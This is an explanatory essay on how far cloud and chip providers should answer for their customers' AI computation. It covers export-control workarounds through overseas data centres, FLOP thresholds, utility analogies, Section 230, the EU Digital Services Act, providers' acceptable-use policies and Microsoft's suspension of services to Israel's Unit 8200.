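# Compute Providers' Responsibility for the Computation They Enable: Self-Governance and Regulation

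## Who the compute providers are and why they are asked to answer for its use

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute providers are firms that supply it by selling chips or servers or by renting out machines. The largest AI systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, and most developers rent that capacity instead of building it. Nearly every ambitious AI project therefore depends on these providers. Governments, researchers and the firms themselves disagree about how far a provider should answer for what its customers compute, and about whether that responsibility should rest on the provider's own rules, a statute, court judgments or controls inside the chip.

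A 2025 deal in Indonesia shows how the question of a compute provider's responsibility comes up. US export rules bar the sale to China of the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to 2,304 of them anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat had the racks running at its Jakarta site by October 2025 and rents them to INF Tech, which Aivres had found as a customer before Indosat bought them.

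INF Tech could not have imported the chips itself, but lawyers told the Journal that all of this was legal. The export rules of the time mainly governed where chips went, not who used them remotely. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, though PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* adds that Inspur, a Chinese company blacklisted in 2023, reportedly owns a third of Aivres's parent company. INF Tech said it does no military research, and Nvidia said its compliance staff had cleared its partners before shipment. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulations.

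The Indonesian deal was small compared with one planned by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 comparable chips belonging to a Malaysian firm, Aolani Cloud, and Nvidia's spokesperson said the export rules allowed such clouds "by design". The rules have since changed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports a US rule of 16 November 2026 that requires suppliers to get a licence before providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

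### From the chip designer to the customer

Nvidia, Aivres and Indosat each sold something different, and each could have stopped something different. The full chain has a few more links.

| Firm | What it sells | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips, and the software for programming them | Choice of buyers, terms of sale, features built into the chip |
| Foundry | Manufacture of chips to the designer's plans | Which designers get production capacity |
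| Server maker | Chips assembled into working racks | Where the finished racks go |
| Data-centre owner | Space, electricity and cooling | The lease, the power supply and the doors |
| Cloud provider | Time on machines, over a network | Customers' accounts and their connection to the machines |
| Reseller | Machine time bought from a cloud provider | Its own list of customers |
| Customer | Its own AI products, if any | The software, the data and the purpose of the work |

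One company may fill several roles in the AI supply chain. Google and Meta, for example, run AI in their own data centres. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) therefore sorts the chain by role (using, hosting, setting up or developing infrastructure) and lets one organisation hold more than one. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, count a company that supplies only itself as a compute provider, because otherwise a large AI developer could escape rules for providers by saying it has no customers.

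In other cases, the roles are split among several companies, which makes it harder to say who "the provider" is. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba in a data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Another data-centre owner, DayOne, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the US blacklisted it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A data-centre landlord can do little more than evict the tenant or turn off the electricity, because it has no ordinary means of stopping one job while leaving the others running.

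A chip designer's involvement does not always end with the sale. On the Indonesian island of Batam, DayOne and the Australian company Firmus plan a campus with 170,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* describes the arrangement with Nvidia as an eight-year revenue-sharing partnership. A seller that takes a share of what its chips earn for eight years has a weaker case for saying that their use is no longer its concern.

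### What the customer rents, and for what

How much of a customer's work the provider handles depends on the service. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider rents out machines, storage and networks, and the customer installs its own software on them. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs some of the software, such as the tools that manage a training job, so more of the customer's activity takes place on systems the provider runs. A company that sells access to a finished AI model offers software as a service. Heim and colleagues exclude that last business from their definition of a compute provider, and they include PaaS only where customers have enough freedom to decide what to compute.

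The customer's computation, or workload, can be of two broad kinds, training and inference. In training, a model learns from a large body of data, and the job may occupy thousands of linked chips for months. In inference, the trained model is given an input and computes an answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. However, popular services run so many copies that inference takes up most AI compute. An older estimate from Amazon's cloud business put its share at 90%.

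This difference limits what anyone can ask of providers. A large training run is one long job for one customer. Misuse of a finished model may be one small job among millions, or it may not run on a large provider's machines at all, because people can copy a published model or steal an unpublished one and run it on modest hardware. Sastry and colleagues conclude that oversight has to begin while a model is in development, because nobody can reliably find every copy later. A duty on compute providers is better suited to overseeing development than to catching misuse.

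### Four properties of compute

The usual form of the argument that governments can steer AI through its hardware comes from the same paper. Sastry and colleagues found compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of an AI system (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms produce it.

Large quantities of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then the usual choice for large training runs, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and a grid connection. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who has found a data centre still does not know which models are in it, or whether it does AI work at all. To learn that, the inspector needs the owner to monitor the machines and report on their use, which raises privacy problems. So even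 with the most physical of the four properties, the inspector depends on what the provider is willing or obliged to disclose.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip working on one job is also unavailable for another. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they have been published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. With chips, the power to exclude passes to whoever receives the hardware. Nvidia could have refused to supply Aivres, and Aivres could have refused to supply Indosat. Once the racks were running in Jakarta, only Indosat could shut INF Tech out, unless the chips themselves contained some form of remote control.

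Compute is also easier to quantify than talent, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. A few companies dominate its supply. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, mostly from 2020 to 2023, only the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the data-centre graphics chips used for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China.

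The paper warned that these shares could change. The cases above suggest a different weakness, that the market is less concentrated towards the customer's end of the chain. Indosat is a telephone company, and Aolani Cloud was formed only in late 2023. A rule that depends on having few firms to watch will work better on chipmakers than on firms that rent chips out.

Writers on the subject now generally accept the four properties, though not all think they support the conclusions drawn from them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that the main compute-based policies assume, without demonstrating, that their controls are technically feasible.

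### Counting a training run

Lawmakers have relied most heavily on compute being quantifiable. They measure a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

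The number of operations follows from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the job achieves in practice. It is always well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

A customer who wants to carry out 10^26 operations in 100 days would need roughly 29,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion per second, or about 3.4 × 10^21 over the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days.

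Utilisation is the weakest assumption in this calculation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats a worked example from the European Commission in which 370,000 hours on H100s come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies utilisation of about 49%, at which the customer above would need only about 24,000 chips. An error of this size matters mainly near a threshold.

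The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models list a second method, which estimates compute from the model's architecture. For language models, the usual approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word fragment) of training data. The Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer can use either method. A provider that rents out bare machines knows the chips and the hours but not the parameters or the tokens, so it can use only the hardware formula.

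INF Tech's chips in the Jakarta deal are faster than H100s. By the same arithmetic, even at an H100's speed and 40% utilisation, 2,304 of them would pass the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in about 127 days.

### What "responsible" can mean

Heim and colleagues argue that providers should answer for how their compute is used because each one stands between the regulator and many AI developers, and already knows from billing which customers use the most compute. Governments have long used private firms in such positions as gatekeepers, third parties that can stop wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. Banks must check their clients' identities and block illicit transfers, and airlines must refuse certain passengers. Cloud firms already have legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and personal data. Heim and colleagues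 would add duties only for the largest AI workloads, those costing tens of millions of dollars or more.

The argument shows that providers could oversee how their compute is used, but it doesn't settle whether they should or on whose behalf. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a provider able to enforce a state's export controls could, under different governance, do the monitoring for a shared public pool of compute. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable.

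People who call a provider responsible may also mean different things. Some mean a promise the provider has made. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, a condition Nvidia set itself and can drop. Others mean a legal duty, such as obtaining a licence or checking an identity, where the state can punish a failure even if nobody is harmed. Others mean liability, where an injured person sues and a court decides whether the provider's conduct contributed enough to the injury that it should pay.

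As the lawyers interpret the law, Indosat broke no legal duty by renting to INF Tech, and the press accounts mention no injured party who could sue. Someone who still calls the deal irresponsible must mean that Indosat or its suppliers should have promised more, or that the law should have required more.

The main positions in the dispute differ over which kind of responsibility to rely on, and whether to impose any:

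- Suppliers should not police computation, and the customer alone should answer for what it runs.
- Providers should govern themselves, through their choice of customers and through acceptable-use policies, the parts of their contracts that list forbidden uses.
- Statutes should oblige providers to identify large customers, keep records of their use, verify what they say about it and cut off those who break the rules.
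- Governments should decide beforehand who may rent advanced chips, by extending export licences from the hardware to its remote use.
- Courts should make providers pay when they have carelessly helped a customer do harm.
- Designers should build controls into the chips, such as a check on their location, so that enforcement depends less on whoever holds them.

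## The case that suppliers should not police their customers' computation

Opponents of enforcement by suppliers argue that the same rented chips can model proteins, render a film, train a chatbot or crack passwords, and that the supplier does nothing different in each case. They compare compute to electricity, since a power company is not prosecuted when a forger runs a press on its power. A supplier that tried to judge each use would have to look into its customers' private work and would end up deciding what they may compute.

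### The comparison with utilities

Cloudflare, an American company that shields websites from attack and hosts some of them, made a well-known version of the argument in August 2022. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak wrote that its security services "most closely resemble Internet utilities", and that a telephone company does not cut off a customer for saying racist things. They did not extend the comparison to material on Cloudflare's own servers, where they accepted an obligation to act, for example against malware. Renting out machines is closer to hosting websites than to shielding them, so this argument would still leave most cloud providers with some responsibility.

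Real utilities have duties too. An electricity company keeps an account for each address it supplies and meters its use. American telephone companies must adapt their networks so that the police can carry out lawful wiretaps, though they may apply to recover the cost through their charges. A utility must also usually serve anyone who pays, which compute suppliers have not offered to do. Nvidia, for example, limits how much its cloud customers may earn in China, and a power company could hardly choose its customers that way.

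The electricity comparison also suits small customers better than large ones, because a supplier that signs a contract for months of time on tens of thousands of chips already knows a good deal about the buyer.

Defenders of neutrality also argue that the person who commits a wrong should answer for it. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) applies this principle to illegal content online. Under the Act, users should be liable for the illegal content they provide, and people affected by it should, where possible, settle the matter without involving the provider. But punishing users works only if the authorities can find them, and often only the supplier is in a position to ask customers who they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a US proposal on customer identification, responded to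 attackers who rent machines briefly, abandon them and move on, sometimes through foreign resellers that might not record their identities.

The strongest part of the case may be confidentiality, which is much of what a cloud provider sells. A customer that trains a model on rented machines puts its data, code and finished model in the provider's hands. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop models of their own, so a duty to inspect customers' computation could require them to examine a competitor's most valuable work. Nvidia also cites customers' trust in objecting to remote kill switches in its chips. However, confidentiality is an argument against reading customers' files, and a provider can check who a customer is without opening them.

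### The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain-name companies, asked the US Commerce Department in April 2024 to withdraw the proposal. Most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses, and it wrote at length about cost. The proposal covered only foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. The Coalition also thought the definition of IaaS was so loose that it might include blogging platforms and online file storage. The department's low estimate was that the rule would cover 25 firms, but the census category the Coalition considered the best match has more than 17,000.

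The department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition responded by citing a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. Firms that failed to comply risked civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation.

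The bank figures are a poor guide to what a web host would spend on checking a new customer, and they come from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews. They are more useful for judging a narrower rule, such as the one Heim and colleagues proposed for only the largest workloads. Even the banks' most expensive check, at $4,500, is less than 0.05% of a $10 million contract, and a provider with three such customers could do the checks by hand. Cost is therefore a good objection to a rule that covers every blog, but a weak one to a rule that covers only the largest AI customers.

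Much the same goes for privacy. The Coalition argued that law-abiding people have good reasons to withhold their names and addresses, and that people under repressive governments depend on services that don't ask for them. Providers would also have to store sensitive records for years, including details of who owns their corporate customers. These are real harms to individuals. A company that wants to rent thousands of chips for months has a much weaker claim to anonymity, although it may still want to keep its investors' names from a supplier.

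The Coalition expected foreign customers to leave for providers outside the United States, which would have lower costs and ask fewer questions. Business customers would have the strongest reason to leave, because they would have to disclose their owners and keep that information up to date. Some customers would move to firms more exposed to hackers or foreign governments, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The Coalition did not estimate how many would leave.

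Its best evidence concerned the benefits of identity checks. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in 2023 that such checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers, who could use stolen identities, work through intermediaries or go abroad. The committee also warned that the market in false identities would grow to meet the demand. But it said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the options, so its pessimism also rested on judgement. And it was thinking of hackers, who may need one cheap machine for a few days, whereas someone training a large model can't move a job that uses tens of thousands of linked chips from one stolen account to the next.

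The proposal would also have made providers report foreign customers' training of large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. On this requirement, the Coalition said that IaaS providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and lack the staff to interpret them. Elsewhere in the same comments, it argued that a rented machine is less dangerous than a criminal's own computer, because the provider controls it and can build systems to detect abuse. It also said that providers automatically compare an account's activity with its past behaviour. These claims can both be true only if providers can detect some kinds of misuse without seeing the work itself, which is a much smaller limitation than being unable to detect any.

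If the department went ahead anyway, the Coalition wanted safe harbours, steps that would automatically count as compliance. Providers could rely on a customer's own word about whether its model met the reporting conditions, and could treat a business customer as American if it signed up from a US internet address. The Coalition itself had warned that attackers can easily disguise their location, and a customer in Shanghai could pass this test with software that sells for a few dollars. The safe harbours would be open only to providers whose policies or contracts let them suspend customers suspected of illegal use, so the Coalition evidently assumed that its members turn some customers away.

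The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that respondents to an earlier consultation, in 2021, generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, though most worried about the cost.

### The supplier as private censor

Civil-liberties groups worry instead that providers would police too much. Protect the Stack is a December 2022 statement from what the Electronic Frontier Foundation described as a coalition of 56 human-rights and digital-rights organisations. The "stack" is the chain of services beneath a website, from payment processors to network operators. The signatories want governments not to require these companies to police content, and the companies not to do so voluntarily, except in rare cases.

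Part of the case against policing by suppliers is that their tools are imprecise. A social network can remove one post, while Amazon's cloud business can only cut off a whole site or account. The people who lose a service may never learn which company in the chain was responsible, let alone how to appeal. Much the same argument applies to AI. A cloud provider that closes a developer's account over one suspicious training job may also stop hospital software running on that account, and the hospital has no contract with the provider.

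The case also rests on precedent. Cloudflare stopped protecting the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019. Cloudflare's Prince and Starzak reported that authoritarian governments then made many more demands for the company to drop human-rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification back to it. A compute provider that shows it can judge what its customers compute can expect similar demands about AI research.

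Those two cases show that providers refuse some customers, and Prince and Starzak acknowledged that Cloudflare keeps its security services from organisations under sanctions. EFF recounted that soon after their post, Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, 48 hours after refusing to do so. Critics of the company think its neutrality was never neutral in effect. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and online crime, found that many sites selling criminal services used Cloudflare's servers to direct visitors to them. Tech Policy Press called the record of such companies "ad hoc and reactive" because they rarely cite a rule that existed before the controversy. If discretion is the problem, a published rule with a right of appeal is a remedy, but a provider can't easily supply that alone.

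The Kiwi Farms case also led EFF to revise its position. The site was soon back online, using free software instead of Cloudflare's protection, and its pages loaded only slightly slower. EFF (2022) concluded that only essential infrastructure must be neutral, that what counts as essential changes over time, and that a company that customers can easily replace should not compare itself to a public utility.

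Under EFF's test, a supplier's private judgement could hurt the largest compute customers most, yet they are also the customers for whom oversight is easiest and most useful. Somebody who needs eight chips can find another provider in an afternoon, so a refusal does little harm. Somebody who needs 30,000 linked chips may have only a few providers to choose from, and a refusal could end the project. This conflict is a good reason to base duties on the customer's identity and the quantity of compute, which a provider can establish without judging the customer's research.

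Some American states have started to treat computation as a liberty. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state and local restrictions on the lawful use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest if they infringe rights to property and free expression. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours such laws, argues that they attract investment in data centres. A similar bill in New Hampshire failed, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Montana's act does not affect federal law, including export controls, and it restrains only government, so a cloud provider in Montana can still refuse any customer.

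### Section 230

The main American law behind the neutral-supplier view is Section 230, enacted in 1996. It bars treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person libelled on a blog can sue the blogger, but not the company that hosts it. Brown (2026) credits this protection with making search engines and social media possible. The protection does not depend on what the host knows, so a host does not lose it merely by ignoring a complaint.

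The protection does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual-property law, communications-privacy law or certain sex-trafficking claims, and states may enforce laws consistent with it. It also does not cover information that the provider helped create. Providers do not have to be neutral to receive it. A separate clause protects providers that in good faith restrict material they consider objectionable, and one of Congress's stated aims was to remove disincentives to blocking software.

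A company that rents out machines for AI training probably counts as an interactive computer service under Section 230. The definition includes any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, and Brannon and Holmes (2024) found in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service report, that courts have applied it to web hosting and may apply it to private servers. The harder question is whether a claim treats the company as the publisher of someone else's words. If a customer's chatbot libels someone while running on rented machines, a suit against the cloud provider would treat the provider as the publisher, and the provider could point out that the words came from somebody else's system. Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, but that uncertainty is a bigger problem for the chatbot's developer, which built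 the system that produced the words.

Now suppose the customer trains a model on the provider's machines and uses it to attack a hospital's network. The hospital would complain that the provider carelessly supplied computing power, not that it published anything. Brannon and Holmes note that Section 230 does not shield activities unrelated to third-party content. It therefore does not clearly protect renting out machines for training. The hospital would still have to prove fault under ordinary liability law.

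### The Digital Services Act

European law protects providers from liability only if they meet certain conditions. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or alter the information. A host is not liable for information it stores for a user if it doesn't know of illegal activity or content, or acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowledge. Anyone can give the host this knowledge by sending a sufficiently precise notice. A provider that deliberately collaborates in a customer's illegal activity loses the protection. Courts and authorities can order even a protected provider to end an infringement.

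The act's preamble lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, and Traficom, the Finnish regulator, also classifies it as hosting. But the act defines hosting as the storage of information, and a customer that rents chips for training is mainly paying for processing. The act's protection for hosts should cover illegal images in a training set on the provider's disks. It is much less clear that it covers harm from the computation, or from a model that is legal to possess. According to the Council of the European Union's text, classification depends case by case on a service's technical functions. A provider outside the protection isn't automatically liable, because the act defines only when a provider cannot be liable and leaves the rest to other laws.

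The act also bars any general obligation on providers to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A law that made cloud companies search every customer's files for dangerous training code would conflict with this ban. A duty to verify the identity of customers above a certain size, or to report how many chips they used and for how long, probably would not, since the provider could comply without examining any stored information. Monitoring in a specific case remains lawful, and authorities can order a provider to hand over details of a named customer. But such an order covers only information the provider has already collected for its service, so a provider that never asked who its customers were may have little to hand over.

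## The case for self-governance

Even without a statute, a cloud provider can write into its contracts the power to ask who its customers are, forbid certain uses and close accounts, and the large providers have done so. Supporters of self-governance want to rely mainly on these private rules. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, came close to stating their position in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a September 2025 message to employees about services that Microsoft had just withdrawn from a military customer. He wrote that Microsoft is a company and not a government, and that like every company "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers".

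Part of the case for self-governance is that providers know their own products well enough to write rules few legislatures would think of. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services, for example, has separate rules for cloned voices. A customer that lets the public create synthetic voices must have each speaker read out a newly generated script, so that nobody can upload a recording of someone else.

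Providers can change their rules quickly. Microsoft issued its AI code in February 2025 and within five weeks added requirements for AI systems that act with little human involvement. Google Cloud (2025) published versions of its acceptable-use policy in July and October 2025 and has replaced the policy at least twice since. The US Commerce Department, by comparison, consulted on identity checks for cloud customers in 2021 and published its proposal in 2024.

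Not every provider uses this freedom. Amazon's general policy dates from July 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The speed also creates uncertainty for customers. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis for licence buyers, points out that Microsoft has moved the terms for other companies' AI models out of its main contract and onto a web page that it can alter without formal notice.

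Contract terms also apply across borders more easily than statutes do. In the case Smith wrote about, an American company relied only on its own terms of service to switch off services for an Israeli ministry that had been storing data in the Netherlands.

Finally, providers have reputations to protect. Smith told employees that protecting privacy has business value because customers need to trust the service. Staff and shareholders can also put pressure on a provider when a customer's conduct becomes a scandal. But misuse hurts a provider's reputation only if it becomes public, and a provider known for cutting off governments may find it harder to win government contracts.

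### How a provider enforces its own rules

Enforcement starts with the acceptable-use policy, which the customer accepts as part of the contract. Even the largest AI developers agree to one. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, attached its policy as an exhibit to its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI and to its contract with Meta.

The provider can review the customer and the intended use before signing a contract. Microsoft has such a review for national-security work, and it restricts some AI services to registered customers it has approved. AWS (2025) requires customers of Amazon's cloud AI services to explain their intended uses whenever Amazon asks.

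Once the service is running, the provider depends heavily on complaints, which may come from other customers, the public, its own employees or the press. Some providers also look for abuse automatically. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes software that classifies the inputs and outputs of AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service without any employee reading them. Amazon can do this because it manages the service the models run on, but a customer that installs its own model on rented machines doesn't pass its text through Bedrock.

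Providers investigate complaints that look serious, but they differ on how much customer information they may examine. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) reserve the right to "access, read, preserve, and disclose" information to enforce the terms. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not open customers' content in the type of investigation it carried out in 2025.

When AWS reasonably believes a customer is storing prohibited content, it notifies the customer, and it may block the content or suspend the service if the customer has not removed the content within two business days. CoreWeave may immediately suspend a customer with a long-term order and then cancel the order, but it must refund the unused part of the price. A provider that enforces its rules against a large customer therefore gives up a lot of money.

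The last step should be an appeal, but neither Microsoft's AI code nor the acceptable-use policies of Amazon, Google and CoreWeave set out a procedure for one. A customer can try to persuade the provider that it made a mistake, or sue for breach of contract. People the customer has harmed are not parties to the contract and have no formal role after the complaint.

### What four providers forbid

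All four companies forbid illegal activity, attacks on computer systems and the sexual exploitation of children. They differ more on AI and surveillance. AWS (2021) has a short general policy and separate rules for its AI services, last updated in January 2025. Google Cloud has one policy for all its services and applies it to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) has no rule about AI, though the company mainly rents out chips for AI.

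| Provider | Rules specific to AI | Surveillance | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Detailed code of conduct | Bans unlawful surveillance, and persistent tracking of a person without valid consent | Loss of access, at Microsoft's sole discretion |
| AWS | Short policy for AI services | Bans unlawful tracking, monitoring and identification | Removal of content or loss of access to it |
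| Google Cloud | General policy extends to AI agents | Not named; bans "unlawful" and "invasive" purposes | Suspension or termination under the contract |
| CoreWeave | None | Not named; bans content meant to invade privacy, and monitoring of systems without permission | Suspension or termination, even for an unintended breach |

A ban on "unlawful" surveillance is hard to apply to a government, because a state can usually point to a law of its own that permits the surveillance, and the provider would then have to decide whose law counts. Microsoft's rule on persistent tracking depends on consent instead, which makes a breach easier to establish. Its code also forbids using the services in any way that can harm individuals, organisations or society. Read literally, this would bar most armies from using the services, so in practice Microsoft has to choose which breaches to act on.

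These rules provide the least coverage of the large training runs that most writers on compute governance worry about. Microsoft and Amazon wrote their AI rules for AI services that they supply. In June 2026, Microsoft confirmed that its code also covers outside models not sold by Azure, its cloud platform (*Summary of Changes*, 2026). SAMexpert reads the change as covering any model that a customer deploys through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. A customer that rents bare machines and trains a model with its own software is probably subject only to the general policy. None of the four companies' rules require customers to disclose a training run above a certain size, or forbid training a model with particular dangerous abilities.

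Compute providers could forbid particular kinds of computation. CoreWeave bans one kind by name, cryptocurrency mining without written permission. It also forbids customers from concealing their identity and requires them to declare that they are not on US sanctions lists. However, CoreWeave "has no obligation" to investigate a suspected breach, so customers and the public can't make it enforce these rules.

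### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented test of a cloud provider's own rules concerns Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. *‘A million calls an hour’*, a Guardian investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 6 August 2025, reported that the unit had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The unit turned to Azure because its own servers were too small. It typically kept the recordings for about a month, so officers could later listen to calls from people who had not been under suspicion when they made them.

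Sources in the unit told The Guardian that officers had used the recordings to research bombing targets in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank. Several also said the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. According to leaked files, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of that data may have belonged to other units.

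How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. According to internal records, Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" and does not seem to have mentioned phone calls. But the leaked documents suggest that Microsoft engineers, who worked with the unit daily on security, understood that the data would include audio files. Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored, and that Nadella had attended only the last ten minutes of the meeting.

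Microsoft had already commissioned one review of the Israeli military's use of its products, and in May 2025 it announced that the review had found no evidence "to date" that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). When The Guardian's report appeared three months later, Microsoft said it had not learned of any surveillance of civilians from the review either.

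The company then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second inquiry, with technical help from an outside consulting firm. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the investigators followed two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it respects its customers' privacy. The investigators therefore never opened the Israeli ministry's files. They worked from Microsoft's own records, which Smith said included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

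These records were enough to support elements of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had violated its terms of service. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeats The Guardian's description of the decision as the first known case of its kind involving an American technology company.

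The case shows that a provider can enforce a rule on surveillance without reading a customer's data, which weakens the argument that enforcement must destroy confidentiality. It gives much less reason to expect providers to detect violations on their own. Most of the records the investigators used must have existed before August 2025, but Microsoft did not act on them until journalists with leaked documents and 11 sources told it what to look for. Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

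Microsoft still supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation, and helps protect the country's networks against attack. A spokesperson for critics of the company told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Microsoft had disabled "only a small subset of services to only one unit".

Human Rights Watch and five other organisations asked Microsoft to review all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributes to abuses. Amnesty International also called for a wider investigation. In May 2026, EFF joined another letter asking Microsoft to publish its findings, and complained that the company had not explained exactly which services it had suspended. EFF treated the earlier departure of Microsoft's Israel chief as a sign of accountability, although Microsoft had not publicly connected it to the inquiry.

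EFF praised the suspension, although it has long opposed content policing by infrastructure companies. It argued that cloud firms "are not powerless bystanders" and choose every day who gets access to their machines. These positions are compatible if a provider's duty covers what a powerful customer does to other people but not what a customer publishes.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and announced five measures:

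- a stronger review before it signs national-security contracts;
- a review of how it oversees employees who hold security clearances outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change, with more attention to conflict zones;
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, highlighted the change on security clearances, which may prove the most useful of the five changes. The Guardian had reported that some of Microsoft's staff in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appeared to know what the unit wanted from the project. An employee sworn to secrecy by a foreign government may be unable to warn the compliance team at headquarters.

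### The standard that companies cite

Both Microsoft and its critics appeal to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states should protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, and both should provide remedies for victims. The Principles don't create legal obligations for companies, but a company that adopts them agrees to look for the harm its business may do, act on what it finds and report on the results, a process known as human-rights due diligence. Human Rights Watch adds that companies should take more care in conflict zones, where the risk of grave abuses is higher.

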